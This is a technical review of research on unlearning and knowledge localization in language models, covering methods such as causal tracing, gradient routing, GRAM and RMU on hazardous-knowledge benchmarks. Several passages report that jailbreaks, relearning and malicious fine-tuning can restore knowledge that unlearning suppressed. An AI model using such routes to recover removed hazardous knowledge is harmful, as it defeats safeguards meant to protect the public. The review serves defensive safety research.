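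The stage could matter because a model can extract the same information in several ways. Damaging the head that carries "Seattle" to the end of the Space Needle prompt makes the answer wrong but leaves "Seattle" in the residual stream at "Needle", where early MLPs wrote it. Another head might extract it when the question is multiple-choice, and a little further training might repair the damaged head. If the early MLPs no longer write "Seattle", later heads have nothing to extract. This assumes that the chosen MLPs contain every copy of the fact. Selecting several layers makes that more likely, but a copy in a later MLP or in an attention head would survive.

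The experiments used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One dataset listed 1,567 athletes and their sports (basketball, baseball or football). To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to predict the athlete's sport, then chose the MLPs where the probe's accuracy rose quickly. These were in layers 2–7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2–8 of the other two models. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, but Guo and colleagues left them out because they might have had other functions, such as joining the parts of a name.

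The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such a probe, so they used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves other paths unchanged. They first patched the direct path from each head and MLP to the output to identify the components that extract the answer. They then patched the paths from each MLP to those components, and counted it as a lookup MLP if this changed the gap between the right and wrong answers by more than 0.02 logits.

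Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned only the selected components. The selections from output tracing, fact lookup and random choice contained the same number of parameters. As further baselines, they trained a random set of MLPs, all the MLPs, or the whole model. In one test, the model had to forget the sport of every basketball player:

| Components trained | Still answers "basketball" | Still answers it in multiple choice | Other athletes correct | General knowledge |
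| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Output tracing did badly. With attribution patching, the model never gave the old answer in the original format but still chose it in 76.7% of the multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup's score of 11.0% is harder to interpret. With four options, a model with no information about an athlete would pick basketball about 25% of the time, so the lower score suggests that the model avoided the answer. A model that had merely learned never to output "basketball" would do well in every column. The random selection may also have failed simply because it used the learning rate that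 worked best for causal tracing.

A second task avoids the problem of the forbidden word. Guo and colleagues gave 16 or 64 chosen athletes a new, false sport and required the model to keep the other athletes' sports unchanged. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often after training at the lookup layers than after training anywhere else. Training at the lookup layers also gave the best results on multiple-choice questions about CounterFact edits.

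In the relearning test, they retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the old knowledge returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. However, the paper's appendix describes the whole-model, all-MLP and both random baselines as "competitive" on this test. On CounterFact, no edited model regained more than 7% accuracy, so relearning couldn't distinguish the methods.

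Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by output tracing, a probe could still read the original sport in some early layers with almost 100% accuracy. It read the original sport least often after edits at the lookup layers, although three of the baselines did about as well in Gemma-2-9B. Much of the contrast with output tracing follows from the design, because attribution patching mostly selected late MLPs. Changing a late layer can't affect the activations before it, so the original sport had to remain readable in the early layers.

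These experiments are strong evidence against using output tracing to choose where to unlearn. There is good evidence that unlearning in the lookup layers holds up better than unlearning in a generic set of MLPs when the question format changes, but much weaker evidence that it holds up better against relearning. Guo and colleagues accept Hase and colleagues' conclusion about causal tracing but object to extending it to every kind of localization.

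### Vectors that encode a concept

Behavioural tests and relearning give only indirect evidence of what is left in the weights. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines the weights directly by decoding the MLPs' value vectors into the words they promote. One vector promoted "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand".

Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B each have 352,256 such vectors. Hong and colleagues discarded 30% of them with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector's top words expressed one concept, and reviewed the highest-rated ones by hand. They then added random noise to each candidate and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed a lot and its answers about others changed little. This left 285 concept vectors, 105 in Llama and 180 in OLMo.

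The table shows how several unlearning methods affected the vectors in Llama. The first column of numbers gives the overlap between a vector's top 200 words before and after unlearning. The other two compare the model's answers with its original ones using BLEU, a score for shared phrasing. In all three columns, 1 means no change.

| Method | Vector's top words | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
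| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, maximum-entropy version | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Ablating the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference and negative preference optimization drastically altered the model's answers but barely changed the concept vectors. They also altered answers about unrelated concepts nearly as much, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage. Restricting a variant of negative preference optimization to the MLP layers, which contain these vectors, made almost no difference (0.983). Training the right layers therefore doesn't guarantee that the right weights in those layers will change.

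Fine-tuning seems to have reduced how strongly the model uses the vectors. For ten selected concepts, the average activation of the concept vector fell from 2.50 to 2.14 after gradient difference, and to 1.42 after DPO, another preference-based method. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, mostly reversed this. The most effective one raised the activation to 3.51 after gradient difference and 2.92 after DPO, both higher than the original model's 2.50 on ordinary questions.

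Ablating the concept vector removed its content and left most other answers intact, but the model still knew something about the concept. Its answers about the concept had a similarity of 0.532 to the originals. Ablating a random vector left this score close to 1, so the concept vector matters. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that other weights probably hold more of the knowledge, and treat changing the vector as a minimum requirement for unlearning. On the ten selected concepts, which were unusually well captured by one vector, jailbreaks also failed to undo the ablation's effect. Similarity stayed below about 0.05 for answers about the removed concept and at 0.7–0.8 for answers about other concepts.

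The benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers found a single vector and confirmed that damaging it changed the model's answers, so we can't use it to estimate how many concepts have such a vector. A vector may also encode parts of other concepts. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues try to address this by splitting MLP vectors into interpretable features and editing only those associated with the target concept.

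### Circuits that move during training

All of these methods choose a location before unlearning begins, but training may change which components matter. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked which components mattered in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 15 datasets ranging from arithmetic to factual questions. They fine-tuned each model on a target task while trying to preserve its performance on another, and repeatedly extracted a circuit, the small set of connected components (here, single weight matrices) on which the task depends.

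For each connection from matrix i to matrix j, they measured the effect I(i → j) of patching it on the model's output. The distance between two circuits is the total change in these effects:

circuit distance = Σ |I_before(i → j) − I_after(i → j)|

If training weakens one connection from 0.8 to 0.2 and strengthens another from 0.1 to 0.7, the distance is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Chen and colleagues also rescale this distance so that it can be compared across tasks.

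Circuits moved in every task tested, even when the model already answered all the training examples correctly. Connections involving attention usually moved more than those involving MLPs. In the paper's rescaled units, the distances in Mistral were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs on a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, and 1.20 and 0.41 on the factual questions of ZSRE. On a task about gendered pronouns, however, the connections involving MLPs moved slightly more.

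Some of this movement may be measurement noise, because circuits extracted from the same model with different samples of the same task also differed. For the repeated-sequence task, the rank correlation between such circuits was 0.66 for attention and 0.85 for MLPs.

If circuits move, freezing everything outside the original circuit may freeze components that the model will need later. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic by training either the 800 components in the circuit or 800 random ones. Both did better than training the whole model, but training the circuit had no clear advantage over training the random components. They then compared the same strategies for unlearning the repeated-sequence skill and biological knowledge from WMDP. They measured forgetting as one minus the accuracy on the unlearned task.

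| Task to unlearn | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on the task to keep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Circuit | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Repeated sequences | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Repeated sequences | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Repeated sequences | Circuit | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For biology, the circuit beat the random selection by about two percentage points on both measures, but for repeated sequences the difference was less than one point. Chen and colleagues conclude that localization has an "illusion of effectiveness" because researchers mostly test it on factual knowledge, where MLPs dominate and the circuit changes location little. "Illusion" seems too strong for the factual case, because if those circuits stay roughly in place, an earlier localization is still useful, though a gain of two points is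 small. The warning applies better to skills that depend on attention, such as following a pattern in the text.

In a further experiment on arithmetic, they fine-tuned the whole model, extracted the circuit from the result, and then restarted from the original model and trained only that circuit. This worked much better than using the original circuit. The method is impractical because it requires doing the training first, but the result suggests that the problem was the outdated circuit rather than localization itself. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) draws a related distinction by treating evidence about location as only one input in deciding which parameters to update and whether to change that selection later. It keeps the unlearning objective fixed while studying these choices.

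### Shared structure and collateral damage

Knowing exactly where a model stores unwanted knowledge wouldn't help much if the same weights also support knowledge worth keeping. In the ROME example, this kind of overlap meant that editing the model to place the Space Needle in Portland also made it place Pike Place Market there. Researchers call this overlap entanglement, and many have assumed that it makes unlearning more harmful to other knowledge.

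Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model while keeping the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. For 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, biology articles could update only a small reserved set of weights in each layer.

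To check that this had worked, they compared the models' final-layer activations on biology articles with those on other articles. By all three measures they used, the two groups were further apart in models with more of the special training, and the largest change came between 40% and 60%.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without using information about which weights were reserved. The comparison below uses each model at the point where its loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

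| Unlearning method | Damage to other knowledge in the most entangled model, relative to the most disentangled ones |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent, which concentrates on confident predictions | About 4 times |
| Weight divergence, which trains on the retain set while moving the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times |
| Representation misdirection, which scrambles activations on the forget set | About 4 times |

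The result for weight divergence is uncertain because the error ranges overlap. Representation misdirection did so little damage that its fourfold difference is between two very small numbers. The clearest evidence comes from weighted gradient ascent, which showed the same fourfold difference on medicine, chemistry and earth science, subjects close to biology that none of the unlearning methods trained on. Representation misdirection showed no clear order among the models on these subjects.

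Wybitul and colleagues distinguish where knowledge is located in the weights from how entangled it is, meaning how much structure it shares with other knowledge. The unlearning methods in their experiment benefited from disentanglement without using any information about location. However, the special training also directed biology knowledge into the reserved weights, so it probably changed the location as well as the entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vary entanglement alone. They also didn't test whether unlearning only the reserved weights would have done even less damage. To judge how much a correct location helps, experimenters need models in which they know which weights hold the knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) takes this approach.

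## Unlearning when the storage location is known in advance

Someone who unlearns a fact from an ordinary model can't check whether they changed the weights that held it, because training leaves no record of where the fact is stored. Checking one localization method against another is circular, because neither has been validated independently. If WAGLE and MemFlex pick the same matrix, it may be only because both rely on gradients, and a matrix can have large gradients on the forget set without storing any of it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues make this objection in *LACUNA*. A proper check needs a model in which the experimenters fixed the location before the model learned the facts.

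### Planting facts by masking gradients

After each batch of text, training moves every weight θ_i a small step against its gradient g_i. To plant a fact, experimenters multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the example x:

θ_i ← θ_i − η · m_i(x) · g_i

Here η is the learning rate, and m_i(x) is 1 if example x may change weight i and 0 if it may not. Suppose a sentence about the Space Needle may change weight 1 but not weight 2, and the gradients for these weights are 0.4 and 0.9. With η = 0.1, ordinary training would lower the weights by 0.04 and 0.09, while masked training lowers weight 1 by 0.04 and leaves weight 2 unchanged.

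The model still uses weights both inside and outside the mask to process the sentence, so the mask restricts only where it can learn from that sentence. A planted fact may therefore depend on weights outside the mask, such as those that recognize the landmark's name. But training on the planted sentences changes only the weights inside the mask, so restoring their old values would remove the fact, provided no other training had happened in the meantime.

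### Random weights instead of located ones

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first compared three localization methods with a random baseline, without planting the knowledge in a known location. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors, then used negative preference optimization (NPO) to remove a tenth of them. Each run could update only 10% of the MLPs' value vectors, chosen by WAGLE, by MemFlex, by how much each vector writes to the residual stream, or at random.

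A model can always forget more by losing more of everything else, so they compared the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention. They blended the weights of the original and the unlearned model in steps of 5%. For each blend, they measured how much of an answer the model had to see before it could complete the rest. If it needs three tokens of a ten-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.7. They plotted what the model kept on the retain set against what it lost on the forget set, and the area under this curve is the first score. The second score is TOFU's own measure of forgetting, taken where general usefulness has dropped to 95% of its starting value. Higher is better for both scores.

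| Value vectors trained | Area, Llama | Forgetting at 95%, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forgetting at 95%, OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Largest contribution | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random vectors scored best in every column, though in Llama their lead over WAGLE in area was tiny. They needed a learning rate six times as high as WAGLE's to reach nearly complete forgetting. WAGLE therefore seemed to find vectors where small changes have large effects, as expected from its gradient-based score, but this sensitivity didn't produce a better trade-off.

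WAGLE normally scores individual weights and MemFlex scores whole modules, so adapting both to value vectors may have put them at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues checked this by running WAGLE in its original form, which trains the top 80% of weights. Training a random 80% still did slightly better, with an area of 0.536 against 0.532. However, about four-fifths of any such random selection would also be in WAGLE's selection, so this check was unlikely to show a large difference.

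### The right tenth against a random tenth

Perhaps all three methods simply picked the wrong vectors. To find out whether the right ones would have helped, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, using all its weights. This reference model has never seen the forget set.
2. They drew 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
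3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the resulting model, once by updating the planted vectors and once by updating a different random 10%.

They did this in both models with four objectives: NPO, DPO, weighted gradient ascent, and representation misdirection (RMU). Each combination of model and objective had two scores, giving 16 comparisons. The planted vectors did better in nine and the random vectors in seven, with no p-value below 0.3.

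Five random seeds per comparison are too few to rule out a small benefit from knowing the location, but any benefit must be minor compared with the effect of other choices. Knowing the location changed the average area by at most 0.007, while using NPO instead of DPO on random vectors in Llama changed it by 0.128. A replication with synthetic personal records and NPO gave an area of 0.482 for the planted vectors and 0.473 for random ones (p = 0.44).

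All four objectives allow the individual vectors to take any values that produce the desired effect, so the objectives might be too imprecise to benefit from a correct location. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct target in Llama, training the selected vectors to make every MLP's output match the reference model's. Random vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as the planted ones did.

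This can happen because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors. Suppose planting a fact added 2 to vector 1's contribution to "Seattle", and the Space Needle prompt activates vector 1 at 1.0 and vector 2 at 0.5. Subtracting 4 from vector 2's contribution to "Seattle" cancels the fact, since 1.0 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The same change damages the output on prompts that activate only vector 2. But an average layer has over a thousand adjustable vectors, which gives training many chances to find combinations of changes that cancel the planted facts and have almost no effect on other prompts.

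Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on updating a fixed set of weights. That seems right for the behaviour they measured. But when they updated random vectors instead of the planted ones, every planted vector kept exactly its trained value. The stored knowledge was therefore fully intact, even though the model scored as well as it did when the planted vectors were updated.

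Exact unlearning is possible only by changing the planted vectors, since resetting them to their values in the reference model would recover that model exactly. But an unlearning objective doesn't include those values, so training may instead change the planted vectors in a way that only hides the answers. A relearning test is needed to tell whether editing the planted vectors gave a more lasting result than editing the random ones.

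### Personal data in scattered weights

*LACUNA* tests unlearning in models where the storage location is known in advance. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Training on text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups then served as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

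Neither model memorized enough with a mask of 1% or 2% of the weights, though a mask that small would have given a more precise location. At 5%, both memorized enough people for the tests, though fewer than with unmasked training, and most general abilities barely changed. A classifier could hardly distinguish the masked weights from the rest (an F1 score of 0.485, where guessing gives 0.438), so the planting left no obvious trace for an unlearning method to exploit.

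To measure whether unlearning reaches the planted weights, Boglioni and colleagues give every weight a score s for how much unlearning changed it:

localization precision = P(s_i > s_j)

Here i is a random weight from the forget set's masks and j is a random weight from outside them. A value of 1 means unlearning always changed the planted weights more than the others, and 0.5 is chance. They tried several versions of s, some of which account for the direction of the change, and report the most favourable one for each method.

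The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference. The oracle uses gradient difference but can change only the forget set's planted weights.

| Method | Answer tokens still correct on the forget set | Localization precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
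| Oracle | 1.6% | 0.915 |

The oracle's high precision follows from its design. It falls short of 1 presumably because some of the permitted weights didn't measurably change. The low scores of AlphaEdit and MemFlex are also partly due to the test's design. These methods choose whole matrices or modules, but the masks are spread evenly through all of them, so about 15% of the weights in any module belong to the forget set, and no choice of modules could score much above 0.5. Boglioni and colleagues also looked for precision within the chosen modules and found none.

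SimNPO can change any weight, which makes its score more informative. A method that changed every weight equally would have a precision of 0.5, so SimNPO's 0.515 means that it did change the planted weights, but barely more than the others.

For the relearning test, they fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about people outside both sets, whose details it had also memorized. They then counted how many of 100 people in the forget set had details leak at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses leaked after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and the fewest after the oracle. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the oracle only tied with SimNPO. This is a mild test because the extra training excludes the forgotten details and adjusts only the last two layers.

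The oracle differs from SimNPO in its objective as well as its location, and the difference in objective could explain some of the oracle's advantage. In the 1B model, the retain loss counted for a fifth as much as the forget loss in the oracle, but only a three-hundredth as much in SimNPO. The comparison lacks a control that applies gradient difference to an equally large random set of weights. Lee and colleagues found no difference when they compared against such a control in their experiment.

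### Finding the storage without finding the better intervention

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps one choose where to remove it. They planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5 7B through either part of the model's own weights (the "backbone") or a LoRA (a pair of small matrices whose product the model adds to a larger matrix). They then computed a storage score for each fact without looking at any unlearning results.

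The score distinguished the two kinds of fact with an AUROC of 0.981. Localization precision is the same measure, applied to weights instead of facts. The value of 0.981 is consistent with a design that had 18 facts in each place, in which the score ranked 318 of the 324 possible pairs correctly.

They next unlearned each fact with NPO, once through the LoRA and once through the backbone, with about six million adjustable weights each time. Unlearning through the LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. Only 17 of the facts were stored in the part of the model where unlearning worked better.

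The figure of 17 out of 36 follows almost entirely from the LoRA winning 35 times, so it doesn't show that the storage location is a worse guide than a coin toss. With 18 facts stored in each place, even a perfect locator could have matched only 17 or 19 times. The LoRA was the better tool for nearly every fact stored in the backbone. The storage score was also a poor guide to how much better the LoRA would do, with a correlation of −0.23, too weak to distinguish from zero with 36 facts.

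Qian and colleagues therefore propose to rank groups of weights by what an unlearning step would do there. For each group g, they use gradients to predict the effect of the actual update if it changed only that group:

Intervention Score(g) = (F_g − max(R_g, P_g, 0)) / (|N_g| + ε)

F_g is the predicted forgetting. R_g and P_g are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other behaviour worth protecting, and N_g is the change on neutral text. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two groups both have N_g = 0.4 and P_g = 0. A group with F_g = 1.0 and R_g = 0.9 scores 0.25, while one with F_g = 0.8 and R_g = 0.3 scores 1.25. The second group has less predicted forgetting but ranks higher because its predicted damage to the retain set is much lower.

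This ranking depends on the objective, as expected if location alone doesn't determine the best intervention. Selections of equal size for NPO and SimNPO had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.143, so they shared only about a quarter of their members.

Qian and colleagues compared their method, the Intervention Score, with ten others, scoring each by the amount of forgetting minus the damage at the end of unlearning. On models that had learned TOFU's fictional authors in the ordinary way, random selection beat seven of the nine other baselines, including WAGLE and MemFlex, under both objectives, NPO and SimNPO. The Intervention Score, with an option to revise the selection late in training, beat random selection by only 0.005 with NPO and 0.007 with SimNPO. It beat WAGLE by 0.136 and 0.298, respectively.

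On *LACUNA*'s 7B model, by contrast, random selection ranked second to last of the ten baselines with NPO and last with SimNPO. All these methods selected whole value vectors, but the masks are scattered over single weights. Each vector of 4,096 numbers therefore contains roughly 600 that belong to the forget set, and no vector contains many more than the others. The better methods' advantage must have come from something other than finding the planted location, perhaps from choosing vectors that the forget set's prompts activate strongly.

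### Why the three experiments disagree

| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* | *Storage Is Not Strategy* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planted location | 10% of value vectors | Scattered weights, 5% per group | LoRA or backbone |
| Alternative to it | Another 10%, same objective | Other methods, other objectives | The other set of weights, same objective |
| Relearning test | None | Mild | None |
| Did the planted location help? | No measurable difference | Yes, most clearly for email addresses | It was the better place for 17 of 36 facts, since the LoRA nearly always won |

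The relearning test is an appealing explanation because a change elsewhere in the network can cancel a planted fact well enough to earn a good score at the end of unlearning, and only later training would show that the fact is still there. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) also warns that localized updates and negligible internal changes can produce similar forgetting scores.

But this difference isn't enough to explain the results. The oracle in *LACUNA* was already ahead before any attempt to restore the knowledge, the stage at which Lee and colleagues found no benefit. It left 1.6% of the email tokens correct, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO. In the 7B model, it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 1.5 points, compared with 28.8 for SimNPO. And on phone numbers and licences, the relearning test didn't distinguish the oracle from SimNPO.

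The change of objective is probably the main reason for the oracle's early lead. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, too, the objective mattered far more than the location. Granularity could also contribute, because whole value vectors and scattered weights may differ in how easily other weights can cancel them. The amount of training could matter as well. Boglioni and colleagues presented their facts in many formats within billions of tokens, and a fact that a model can recall in many ways may be harder for other weights to cancel.

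A decisive experiment would combine the designs. Researchers would plant the same facts in whole value vectors in one model and in scattered weights in another. (Boglioni and colleagues found in early trials that masks made of whole heads and neurons worked about as well for memorization.) They would then apply the same unlearning objective to only the planted weights, to an equal number of random weights, or to all weights, and stop each run at the same levels of forgetting and retention. Finally, they would retrain every model, including a reference model that was never trained on the facts, on half of the forgotten facts and test it on the other half.

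If the planted version relearned as slowly as the reference and the random version relearned much faster, the storage location would matter for removing knowledge, even though it doesn't affect the scores right after unlearning. If both relearned quickly, the problem would be that the objective hides knowledge even when applied in the right place. The first outcome seems more likely because the random version leaves the planted weights untouched, but existing results don't establish it.

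Even a clear answer might not carry over to ordinary models. Normal training can update every weight on every example, so a fact can be stored wherever the gradients are most useful and spread over several layers, whereas the masks force facts into randomly chosen places. The planted facts are also arbitrary, such as an invented person's phone number, and have few connections to the model's other knowledge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalize to models trained with all weights free, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memory in ordinary models may not be very localized.

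### Training that gives knowledge an address

Boglioni and colleagues therefore suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training instead of searching for it afterwards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a general way to do this. The method masks the gradients that flow backward through chosen activations, so that each kind of data mainly trains the part of the network reserved for it.

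In one demonstration, the researchers put a concept into a single coordinate of the residual stream, which ordinary training gives no reason to expect. While training a 20-layer model, they restricted the gradients from the token "California" to the stream's first coordinate in layers 6 to 18. After training, the unembedding vector for "California" was more closely aligned with that coordinate than any other token's. The vectors for "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not restricted the gradients from those tokens.

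Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material absorption. They suggest that once the reserved part has learned something useful, it also helps to predict related text that nobody labelled. This reduces the prediction error on that text, so other weights are less likely to learn the same thing. Absorption would be useful because no one can label every dangerous passage in a training set. In a small model trained on children's stories, they routed stories that mentioned forests or trees into extra neurons, which they then deleted. When some of those stories were unlabelled, this removed more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did.

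However, gradient routing made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data was routed. With complete labels, filtering the data made the model most resistant to relearning, and after accounting for the general damage, gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU.

One experiment routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons was not selective at first, since it raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general text. After 32 steps of repair on general text and some retraining on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above on general text. Perplexity was therefore about 20% higher on virology text and 3% higher on general text, so the removal was real but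 modest.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method. They mask the gradients of the weights themselves, which disturbs the rest of training less than masking the gradients of activations and lets less of the unwanted knowledge into other weights. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training then treated three kinds of article differently:

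| Article | Weights the model uses | Weights it updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else (10% of the rest) | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled (90% of the rest) | All | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The training described in the second row of the table prepares the model for this by teaching the other weights to work without the reserved ones. Lee and colleagues did not train their planted models this way.

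Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes by training small models on stories in English and Spanish while trying to confine knowledge of Spanish to reserved weights. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% had leaked. Leakage was lower in larger models, at least between 8 and 64 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, which supports the idea of absorption.

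The Wikipedia experiments compared the method with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The experiments measured the reduction in performance as a compute penalty, where a penalty of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute.

| Method | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general topics | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
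| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| Reserved weights, deleted | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |
| RMU after ordinary training | – | – | 13 million |

The filters have negative penalties on general topics because the compute they free up goes to more general text. On biology, deletion left a penalty of 99%, slightly above the filters' 95–96%.

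The last column, the most relevant to storage, shows how much biology text the model needed in further training to match an ordinary model's loss. Wikipedia's biology articles contained about 137 million tokens, so the model with deleted weights needed two-thirds of the original amount, which is close to learning the subject again. The model unlearned with RMU needed less than a tenth. Some of this resistance to relearning may arise because deletion left the whole model slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues started the filtered models from equally weak checkpoints, the curves for deletion and the weak filter converged in the later stages.

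The separation also made the model poor at biology before the reserved weights were deleted. The penalty was 85%, so the model couldn't serve as an expert version for trusted users. A looser form of masking cut this penalty to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was still 88%. All these results are losses measured in models too small to test meaningfully for dangerous abilities. Deletion also can't stop someone from supplying the missing information in the prompt.

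*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several removable modules in one model, an approach called GRAM. It adds a small group of neurons to every MLP for each sensitive subject. On text about virology, the model uses its general weights together with the virology module, but training changes mostly or only the module. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code, each subject making up about 0.25% of the data. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the removal largely survived malicious fine-tuning. Such fine-tuning restored most of the knowledge removed by MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after ordinary training.

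Training a model on filtered data and adding the sensitive subjects later through LoRAs also achieves this separation, and it worked about as well as GRAM when all the data had labels. When half of the labels were missing, GRAM removed more of the sensitive knowledge than either the LoRAs or filtering. GRAM did about as well as filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the subjects that were meant to be removed.

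Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, a problem for both masking and filtering.

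## Safety interventions at chosen layers

Most models have no weights reserved for dangerous knowledge, so safety methods usually act on a finished model, and many specify the layer at which to act. The requirements for that layer depend on the method's purpose. A monitor only reads activations and raises an alarm, so it needs a layer where harmful content is readable. Steering changes activations, so it needs a layer from which the change affects the output. Durable removal has to block every route by which the model could produce the behaviour, including routes it doesn't normally use.

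### Pushing activations toward a random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both the test of hazardous knowledge that earlier sections mentioned and an unlearning method. The method's best-known form is representation misdirection (RMU). Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

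loss = E_forget ‖h(x) − c · u‖² + α · E_retain ‖h(x) − h_original(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the residual stream after a chosen layer l, u is a fixed random unit vector, and c sets the target's length. The first term pushes the activations for every hazardous passage toward the same meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for other text as they were in the original model. The layers above l then receive almost no information about the hazardous question. Dang and colleagues found that the model became less confident in its next-token predictions and gave wrong or nonsensical answers.

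An early version of the method, called CUT, used a meaningful direction instead. It subtracted the activations for a prompt beginning "You are an expert at" from those for "You are a novice at", and pushed the activations for hazardous text along the difference. In Zephyr-7B, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The version with a random vector did about as well in Dang and colleagues' tests, lowering biology from 63.7% to 28.8% and general knowledge from 58.1% to 56.8%, so the direction doesn't seem to need any connection to the knowledge being removed. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random target with a vector associated with truthfulness, and the models became more truthful while still unlearning, so RMU is a kind of steering that training builds into the weights.

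Li and colleagues chose the layer l by trial, searching from the third layer to the last, and found it sufficient to update layers l − 2, l − 1 and l. They trained only the MLPs in these layers because they took MLPs to encode a model's knowledge. Anything the other layers store about the topic remains in their weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that further training can restore the knowledge.

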